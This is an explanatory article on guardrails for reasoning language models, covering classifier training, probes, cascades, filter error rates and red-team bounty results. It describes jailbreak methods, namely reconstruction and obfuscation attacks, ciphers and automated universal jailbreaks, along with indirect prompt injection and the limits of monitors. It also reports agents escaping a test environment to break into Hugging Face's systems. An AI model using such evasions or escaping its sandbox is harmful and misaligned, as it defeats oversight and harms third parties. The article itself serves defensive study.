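# Content moderation and guardrails for reasoning language models

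## Reasoning models and the points where they can be filtered

Companies that offer language models to the public try to keep people from using them for serious harm, such as building weapons or breaking into computer networks. They do this partly by training the model itself and partly by adding guardrails, which are components outside the model's training that check, block or report its inputs, outputs or actions. Most guardrails are classifiers, which are smaller programs that read a text and return a verdict or a score. A filter is a classifier whose verdict can block or reroute a request in real time.

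Filters were developed for chatbots, which produced little text between a question and its answer. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write intermediate steps before it answers or acts. It learns this through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the models learn to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. The text of these steps is called the reasoning trace, and providers often hide it from the user or show only a summary. With tools such as a web browser or a terminal, the same model works as an agent, which writes some steps, issues a command, reads the result and writes more steps, sometimes for hours. In a supervised laboratory test, GPT-6 Astra spent 29 hours attacking a web browser before it first broke in.

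### One request from prompt to log

A user might ask an agent to find and fix the security holes in a piece of server software. The software's owner might well make this request, but so might an attacker who only wants to find the holes.

An input classifier reads only the prompt. It runs before the model produces any output, so in principle it can prevent all of it, but a flagged request doesn't have to be refused. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, to steer the reply. The company's newer models also use a fallback, in which a less capable model takes over the flagged request. The main weakness of filtering at this point is that the classifier has so little information. For example, the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, allow a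 search for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the latter is more commonly an offensive technique. The prompt may not reveal which of the two the user wants searched.

The model then starts writing its trace. A monitor that can read the trace can see a plan before any of it happens, and the trace may be the first text that shows whether the plan is to repair the server or break into it. If the trace is hidden, only the provider can filter it. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trace can contain harmful detail even when the answer is a refusal, so the trace itself also needs checking. Another kind of filter, the probe, reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to each word, rather than the text. OpenAI uses probes on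 GPT-6 Astra for higher-risk uses. If the activations resemble those that precede harmful content, the system pauses the stream of text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then resumes the stream or stops it for good.

With the first tool call the model moves from words to acts. A filter between the proposal of a call and its execution can still stop the act, and it can have plenty of context to work with. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a study of how agents fail when they use tools, the guardrails run before each tool execution and receive the conversation history, the list of available tools and the proposed calls. A classifier built for text may still judge the wrong thing. *AgentTrust* (2026) illustrates this with a command that erases an entire file system: the verdict of a general content classifier depends on the words around the command, whereas what matters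 is that nobody can undo it. (*AgentTrust* proposes a rival filter for actions, so the criticism is not disinterested, but it is hard to dispute.)

Checking every call before it runs also takes time. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra therefore runs alongside the agent. It reads the trace, actions and conversation, and can pause or end the work when it detects something severe. OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

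Tool results are new input that the user did not write. A web page or a file can contain instructions that a third party planted to redirect the agent, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. A filter on tool results can keep the planted text away from the model, though it cannot undo the call that fetched it. It can also protect privacy. The study *guardscope* (2026), which examines which actions such controls check, lists components that find and redact sensitive data passing between agent and tool. Training has helped a good deal against planted instructions. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the success rate of the defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so roughly one attack in 500 still succeeded.

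The final answer is the last text that a filter can hold back, and if the answer streams to the user as the model writes it, the filter can only cut off the remainder. An output classifier reads only the answer, which Anthropic found to be a weakness. For example, an answer that appears to be about food flavourings is easier to recognise as harmful when read with a prompt that used the phrase as code for something else. The company replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and response together. For an agent, though, the final answer may be the least important text to filter, because the agent has already acted by the time it writes it, whether it was patching a server or breaking into one.

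After that, only the stored log remains. A log cannot prevent the request it records, but it is the only place where separate requests can be compared, and some attacks can be detected only that way. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who submits several hundred slightly different versions of the same request until one gets through. This is a form of jailbreak, a term for any way of getting a model past its safeguards. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, a change for business customers whose contracts had promised that it would keep nothing. Many of them, particularly in regulated industries, had difficulty accepting this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a compromise in which the log is stored in the customer's own cloud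 account and Anthropic's automated systems search it for patterns. OpenAI has the same problem, because its checks for customers with zero retention judged each interaction individually, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previews a way of checking across interactions as well.

A provider that finds a concerning pattern in its logs can act on the account. OpenAI may add monitoring, restrict access to biological or cyber capabilities, or ban the user. These measures may prevent future requests, though they don't affect those already made.

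### Training inside the model, guardrails outside it

All of these checks sit outside the model. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they do both partly for practical reasons. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos, which has looser filters, to vetted people and organisations. This lets Anthropic treat a verified security researcher differently from an anonymous user without training a second model.

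Guardrails are also quicker to change. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it did not yet have a classifier that could identify the dangerous ones precisely enough. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should flag, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Waiting for the better classifier would have delayed the whole model's release by weeks or months.

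Training can teach a model to give answers between full compliance and refusal, which a filter that can only pass or block text cannot do. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, which provides online crisis support, on how Claude should respond to people who mention self-harm, so that the model would neither refuse to engage nor misread what the person meant.

The main reason to use both refusal training and filters, however, is that each sometimes fails. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test of Astra with its production filters off, using a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests concerning cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts were deliberately hard, so the remaining 8.5% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, but an attacker will use the prompts that work. If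 a filter applied after the model missed one in ten of these attacks, and its mistakes were independent of the model's, 0.85% of the attacks would succeed. If the same trick gets past both, the filter adds very little. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological misuse separately from the classifiers. This makes shared weaknesses less likely but can hardly rule them out, since both layers are neural networks trained on examples of similar requests.

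Safety engineers call this layering defence in depth. The *Second Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an assessment of the science of AI risk, compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. Assessments of how well the layers work differ, perhaps partly because they were made at different times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) found that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Seven months later, Anthropic judged jailbreaking the cyber safeguards of Fable 5.1 to be extremely difficult, though not impossible. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the system was also newer. Neither assessment is very reassuring about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

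### From word lists to language-model classifiers

Before chatbots existed, websites moderated posts by blocking those that contained words on a list, which also blocked innocent uses of those words and missed simple misspellings. Statistical models that scored comments for toxicity followed, the best known of which is the Perspective API. OpenAI and Microsoft later offered free or paid services that scored text in several categories of harm. By 2023 developers were reusing these tools to guard chat assistants, and Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that the tools were poorly suited to this. The tools did not distinguish a user's request for information from the model's reply. Each enforced a fixed policy, customers could not retrain any of them for their own purposes, and the underlying models were small.

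The replacement that the team built at Meta was a version of Llama 2, a language model, with seven billion parameters. Expert red-teamers, whose job is to attack safeguards with permission, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the team used three quarters of them for training. Operators supply the policy as a numbered list of categories, with a plain description of what counts as a violation, and can change it by editing the list. Rewording the instruction switches the same model from judging prompts to judging replies. More recent systems also let the classifier reason. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content in a sensitive domain, then has a reasoning model review it against a detailed taxonomy. In some launches this safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing power.

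### Error rates when harm is rare

Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" can be used as a score. Many other filters also produce scores. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter flags everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless requests, so the operator has to decide how to balance the two.

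Four measures describe the result. The true positive rate, also known as recall, is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that really are harmful. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

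It is high only if both are high. Unlike the two rates, precision depends on how much of the traffic is harmful.

Take a service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harm and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. One day's results look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

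Precision is 95 divided by about 10,095, or slightly under 1%, so about 99 of every 100 exchanges the filter stops are harmless, even though it stops only one harmless exchange in a thousand. For half of the alarms to be genuine at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to one in 105,000. These numbers are invented but plausible. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for its filters, which at this volume would mean 5,000 refusals a day.

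Benchmark scores don't reveal this, because benchmarks contain a far larger share of harmful prompts than real traffic does. In Wu and colleagues' collection, 57% of the prompts are unsafe. The filter in the example would have a precision of 99.9% and an F1 score of about 97% on such a mixture, but its F1 score is below 2% on the daily traffic in the table. On their own prompts, Wu and colleagues measured an F1 score of 39.91% for the original Llama Guard and 91.17% for PolyGuard-8B, a newer classifier. That is a real improvement, but an operator could not use these scores to work out how many customers either filter would stop by mistake.

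The same arithmetic favours a cascade, in which a filter that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. Anthropic screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic for cyber misuse with a probe and sends what the probe flags to a trained language-model classifier. In the example, the second filter would read some 10,000 exchanges a day instead of 10 million. If it confirmed 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, but the system would miss five more harmful exchanges. The 1% is probably optimistic, since the harmless exchanges that reach the second filter are the ones the first one wrongly flagged.

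The example also assumes that each exchange is either harmful or harmless by itself. An agent may take hundreds of steps in a day, none of which looks wrong, and the threats OpenAI planned for with Astra include users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools. A recall of 95% is also measured against attacks the testers knew about, and attackers change their methods when a filter stops them. This leaves open whether filters still work when the model plans over many steps, and how developers keep them current.

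## How classifiers are trained and how they stop an answer midway

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but developers have very few for the most serious harms. Requests for help with a chemical weapon are rare in real traffic, and harmful answers are rarer still because the models usually refuse. Anthropic therefore had language models write the examples. Two papers on the filters it trained this way are probably the fullest public account of any commercial system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues), published a year later, describes a redesign made after testers had found ways past the first version.

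### Written rules turned into training data

The constitution in the name is a list of plain-language rules that define which content is harmful and which is harmless. For chemical weapons, the rules classify purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. The classifier needs examples of both, because if all its chemistry examples were dangerous, it would probably flag all chemistry.

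The team gave these rules to a helpful-only model, which is trained to be useful but not to refuse. The model wrote queries in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any refusals. The team then translated and paraphrased the examples and combined them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the content whatever its wording. The team also had the helpful-only model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The ordinary, harmless conversations in the training set came from outside contractors, not from Anthropic's customers.

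The finished classifier doesn't take the constitution as input, whereas Llama Guard is given its policy each time it runs. So to change what the classifier blocks, the developer has to retrain it on new data, as Anthropic did with the biology filter on Fable 5.

The first version consisted of an input classifier and an output classifier, both language models fine-tuned on this data. The output classifier could not interpret answers written in a private code, so the team trained the input classifier to block prompts meant to set up such a code.

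### Scoring an unfinished answer

The output classifier produces a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as one score passes the threshold. Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that checked only the finished answer would act after the user had already seen it.

To check an unfinished answer, an ordinary classifier would have to reread it from the beginning each time. If it checked a 1,024-token answer after every 32 tokens, it would read 16,896 tokens in all. Sharma and colleagues instead added a small layer to the classifier, called a value head, that turns the network's state at each token into a score. The classifier keeps its earlier computations, so it reads each token only once.

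The training labels cover whole answers and don't mark where the harm begins. For an answer with tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_T$ and a label $y$, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, the classifier learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability, estimated from the first $T'$ tokens, that the whole answer will be harmful. The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ equals $-\log p$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so it grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the usual loss for predicting the next token and limits overfitting.

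Two natural ways to compute $p$ are to use the score at the current token, which is simpler, or the highest score so far. The highest score more closely matches how the system works in use, where it can't take back a decision to stop, so one high score ends the answer even if the rest would have been harmless. But with this method only one token in each answer supplies a learning signal, and training can become unstable. The team started with the current score and shifted gradually to the highest score, finishing the switch three quarters of the way through training.

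Other streaming filters also stop at the first alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several of them, counts an example as unsafe if the filter triggers at any time. Under this rule, the longer a harmless answer is, the more likely it is to be stopped by mistake. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, a 2,000-token answer would have a 0.2% chance of being wrongly stopped, which is four times the total refusal rate that Anthropic reports for its current design. Real scores at neighbouring tokens are far from independent, but a streaming filter still needs some protection against isolated spikes.

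### What the 3,000 hours of attacks tested

The first paper is best known for three results, though no single system achieved all of them. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and the filters raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype in a bug bounty, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a technique that could extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To count, an answer needed at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard for all ten questions. Based on usage logs, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, with 3,000 near the bottom of the range. However, the prototype refused about 44% of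 ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

One report seemed to succeed at first because a bug in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The 0.38 points and the 23.7% come from a later pair of classifiers, which the team built from a smaller model and trained on a constitution covering only chemical weapons. The team tested these only with automated attacks. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of attack prompts of kinds absent from the training data, compared with 14% without them. The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. When the team applied the improved method to the broader constitution that the red-teamers had faced, the false positive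 rate was about 1.74%, which is much better than 44% but still too high for most customers.

A further test measured each part's contribution on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% of the time against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many red-teamers had reworded the questions until they no longer asked for anything very harmful. Anthropic has since said that a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers produced one universal jailbreak.

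### Reading the prompt and the answer together

In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that worked against the pair of classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, and the model reassembles them. No single piece looks harmful, so the input classifier misses the request. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, as in the food flavourings example.

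The exchange classifier that replaced the pair reads the prompt first and then scores the answer in batches of tokens as they arrive, with the prompt still in its context. This makes reconstruction easier to spot, because the model often reassembles the pieces visibly when it starts to reply. The team didn't have to train a new classifier, because it found that its standard input classifier already worked well when it was given the answer too. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the old pair, since a larger model now read the answers.

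To compare the two designs, the team ran another bounty with eight questions. It defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that obtained answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the old design over 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two in the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, but it took 100 hours to find. The old design was guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the new one Claude Opus 4, so the classifiers weren't the only difference between the tests, although the earlier paper had suggested that the classifier matters more than the model behind it.

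### What a disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to decode a request and encode its answer has less capacity left for the problem itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% when asked normally, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. The first disguise therefore removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 85%.

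Jailbreaking can make a model much less capable, which for a while looked like a useful extra defence against anyone who got past the filter. This loss of capability is shrinking as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on a range of Claude models, using five biology and science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Much of the difference arose because the larger models could read ciphers that the smaller one could not. Scores fell more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions of recall, though the researchers consider this pattern only suggestive because they used just five benchmarks.

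The average also makes the defender's position look better than it is, because an attacker doesn't pick a jailbreak at random. The strongest one in the study, which an automated search had optimised against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 2%. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded the latest deployed classifier between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar result in long agent tasks. OpenAI used its own automated search to find a universal jailbreak, then tested it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI patched the filters. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers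 stop relying on lost capability when they argue that a model is safe, and this seems right.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

The exchange classifier was more robust than the old pair but required too much computation to run on every conversation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a smaller exchange classifier in front of it. A false alarm at this first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't inconvenience the user, so the team could set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of its known attacks, even though this sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage.

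Take the cost of running the second stage on everything as 1. The first stage costs about a third of that and reads everything, while the second reads a tenth:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The cascade costs 43% as much as the large classifier alone, and the first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%. By itself this would make the system 2.3 times cheaper. The team reports a 5.4-fold reduction, because it had also moved to a newer, more efficient model for the second stage and tuned the software around it. (It credits the new second stage alone with a threefold saving, which would multiply to nearly seven, so some of these figures must be loose.)

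By the same calculation, compute use could not fall below a third even if the first stage never escalated anything. A better second stage would hardly help, so the next saving had to come from a first stage that used almost no compute.

### A probe on every token

The guarded model computes its activations anyway, and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results:

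$$p(y=1 \mid x_{1:t}) = \sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\big)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The sum in brackets is called a logit, and the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50%, and large negative logits give probabilities close to zero. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

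*Undercurrent* (2026), a software library for running probes on live models, notes that probes can find signs of trouble in the activations before any harmful text exists, while a text filter has to wait for the text. The main difficulty is keeping track of which activations belong to which user, because servers process tokens from many users' requests in the same pass and rearrange them at every step. If the software gets this wrong, the probe may stop the wrong person's answer.

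*Constitutional Classifiers++* made two changes to the way the probe learns. The first deals with spikes. Instead of the logit at one token, training uses the average over the last $M$ tokens, with $M = 16$:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(W^{\top}\psi_{t-k} + b\big)$$

Averaging the scores keeps a single odd token from getting an answer flagged, but a harmful passage still raises the average within about a sentence. In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gradually gives old scores less weight and requires storing only one number per conversation.

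The second change addresses a problem with the labels, which again apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations begin with the same chemistry lesson, then one turns to a weapon and the other to a homework question. If every token counts equally, the lesson is labeled "harmful" in the first conversation and "harmless" in the second, so the probe does best by scoring this harmless lesson at 50%. The probe learns to predict how often training conversations with a similar opening turn harmful. That rate is far too high for real traffic, because developers fill training sets with harmful examples.

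The remedy is to weight the tokens by the probe's own scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The weights add up to 1 and rise steeply with the score. The constant $\tau$, which the team set to 1, controls how steeply. Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 positions in a harmless opening, each with an averaged logit of −4, and then 20 harmful positions at +3. The opening receives less than half a percent of the weight, so its misleading label has almost no effect. Now take a harmless exchange with 119 positions at −4 and one at +3. That one position receives 90% of the weight, and training lowers its score sharply. This suits a filter that ends the answer at the first alarm. If the probe misses a harmful exchange altogether, the weights still add up to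 1, so training raises the scores of the positions that scored highest.

Both changes helped, and together they worked best. The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work it had kept out of the training data, and set all the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. Using every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It beat the small first-stage classifier from the cascade and almost matched the large one, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Anthropic argues that a model's internal state is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. This test can't confirm that, because nobody adapted the attacks to the probe.

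The probe and the text classifier also tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on the attacks were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and averaging them worked better than either alone. In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then rests on both logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

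If the probe gives +2 (88% harmful) and the classifier −3 (5%), the combined score is −0.25, or 44%. The classifier can reverse the probe's result, but the probe's score still counts. The classifier checks only what the probe escalates, so an attack that the probe misses never reaches it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a slightly different cascade at Google, which accepts the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends only the 8% in between to a language model. This cascade made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

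### How much better the newer filters are

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems. The refusal rate for the last one comes from a shadow deployment, in which the filter scored a month of real traffic. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from the counts, assuming that flaws turn up at random.

| System | High-risk flaws / attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | 95% range | Relative compute | Refusals |
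|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear from the arithmetic. If the cascade uses 27.8, and that is 43% of what its second stage would use alone, the second stage alone would use about 64. Running that stage on 5.5% of traffic would use 3.5, which matches the table, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% extra computation when the filter guards Claude Opus 4.

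The gain in robustness is much less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one flaw, after 30 hours of work. The ranges for all four systems overlap. If the first and last systems were equally strong, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the last one about 15% of the time. The evidence that reading prompt and answer together helps is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do so had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the one that doesn't, and chance would produce that about one time in 22. That figure overstates the evidence, because attempts aren't independent. One person may make thousands while refining a single idea. The organisers also raised the top reward and replaced four of the eight questions partway through. The table gives no real basis for ranking the three newer systems against one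 another.

Anthropic announced an 87% drop in the refusal rate, which compares 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt version of the old design in the table, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

Who was attacking matters more than any of these rates. No participant in the bounty found a single technique that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage cascade. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In January 2026 Anthropic said that nobody had yet found one for the final system. By May, Zhu and colleagues had the automated attack that evaded the deployed classifiers almost every time. The number of flaws bounty hunters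 find per thousand attempts is a fair measure of how hard the filter is for skilled amateurs to beat, but a poor guide to how well it withstands automated search by a well-resourced group.

### Topic filters and token-by-token labels

The first stage of OpenAI's cascade checks only whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, and the reasoning model behind it judges whether the conversation is harmful. Anthropic's first stage screens for harm directly. A topic filter should be harder to fool, since an attacker has to hide the whole subject, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as biology homework, to the reasoning model. That probably helps to explain why OpenAI's safety reasoning has at times used so much computing power.

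In July 2026, OpenAI added probes for the two larger GPT-5.6 models. It has to train separate probes for each model because their activation patterns differ. OpenAI reports that the whole system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases on a deliberately difficult test set. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts, which a real attacker can't. The same safeguards now protect the smaller GPT-6 models, and GPT-6 Astra has a strengthened version. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak of that version that met OpenAI's criteria, but unlike the institute, they were working for OpenAI.

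The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions of an open filter from Alibaba's Qwen team. One checks finished text. The other works during streaming, scoring each token as it arrives and labeling it safe, controversial or unsafe. Anthropic's probe uses a loss function designed to cope with crude labels, whereas the Qwen team tried to produce better labels by finding the exact token at which each harmful answer in its training data becomes harmful.

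It did so in two steps. For every token in the answer, several language models continued the text from that point, and the full-text filter judged the results. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. This test alone would place the boundary too early, since a model can produce harmful text after an innocent beginning. So a large language model also judged the text up to that token, with instructions not to guess what might follow. The first token to fail both tests marked the boundary, and everything after it took the label of the whole answer. The method takes a lot of compute, but a developer runs it only once, in training. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) takes an intermediate approach and trains its probe on labels for chunks of a conversation.

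The streaming version of Qwen3Guard raises an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row, which is much lighter smoothing than Anthropic's 16-token average. Across the benchmarks, it scored around two points lower than the version that classifies the finished text. That seems a small drop for being able to intervene midway, given that the streaming version has to classify an answer before it is complete.

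The team also measured how promptly the filter reacts. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the filter's first alarm fell within that sentence in 86.0% of them. It did worse on another 569 samples that included the reasoning trace as well as the answer, detecting the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes the slower detection to the traces' informal, unstructured style. A delay of 128 tokens can matter, because the bug in Anthropic's prototype let through at most that many and still made one report look like a universal jailbreak.

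## Checking the reasoning text as well as the answer

Other filters besides Qwen3Guard also do worse on reasoning traces than on answers. Most guardrails were trained on questions and finished answers, which differ from traces in length and style. In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that answers in the usual test collections run to about 500 tokens, while traces can exceed 3,000. Traces are also full of words such as "wait" and "however", because the model tries an idea, objects to it and sometimes comes back to it. Developers reward models mainly for their final answers, so the trace is freer to contain things that the answer would not.

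In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to hide mace, a self-defence spray, from airport security. The model describes ways of doing it in the trace, then refuses in the answer. An output classifier would correctly pass this answer, but a user who can see the trace already has the information.

The trace can also give early warning. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trace monitor that OpenAI now uses was not running at the time. In its report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI estimates that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier. OpenAI made this estimate about its own tool and with hindsight. Still, a filter on the final answer could hardly have helped, since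 the agents did the damage through their actions.

### Who can read the trace

Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read its whole reasoning trace. In 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that almost all commercial providers showed their models' traces too, naming Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 as examples. Several companies now hide the trace or show users only a summary.

Hiding the reasoning trace prevents the leak in the mace example, as long as the answer doesn't repeat the harmful detail. It also gives the provider time to check the whole trace before the user sees anything. Showing a summary is a compromise, but the summary needs its own filter because it can repeat the harmful detail.

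When a provider hides the reasoning trace, fewer people can check the model. A business that builds a product on the model can't run its own guardrail on the trace, and outside researchers have to rely on the provider's account of what the traces contain. Some get access by arrangement, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it read the full traces of Claude Mythos 5 before its release. With open-weight models everyone can read the trace, but an attacker will run the model without a trace filter, so the filter protects only the customers of a company that chooses to use one.

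### Eighteen guardrails on 5,000 traces

Wu and colleagues built *TRACE* to measure how well guardrails judge each part of a reasoning model's output. They took 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese from two public collections. The unsafe prompts covered nine kinds of risk and ten kinds of attack, and the safe ones came from real conversations. Four models responded to every prompt. Two were the small open models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the other two were copies of these edited to suppress refusals.

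Three larger language models labelled each prompt, trace and answer as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was kept. Each model also had to quote the passage that justified its label. If none of the models in the majority quoted a passage that appeared in the text, a human took over the labelling. The team tested 18 guardrails on the final collection of 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer.

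The second row of this table shows the F1 score of a filter that flags everything. This score is calculated from the share of unsafe items and is not from *TRACE*.

| | Prompts | Traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share labelled unsafe | 57% | 46% | 45% |
| F1 from flagging everything | about 73% | about 63% | about 62% |
| Average F1 of the 18 guardrails | 75.75% | 66.31% | 70.53% |
| Best F1 | 91.17% | 84.26% | 86.11% |

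Wu and colleagues conclude that traces are the hardest part to judge. The average F1 scores support this less strongly than they appear to, because F1 rises with the share of harmful items. The average guardrail scored only about three points above the useless filter on both prompts and traces, so much of the nine-point gap between prompts and traces may come from their different shares of harmful items. The gap between traces and answers is stronger evidence, since almost the same share of each is unsafe.

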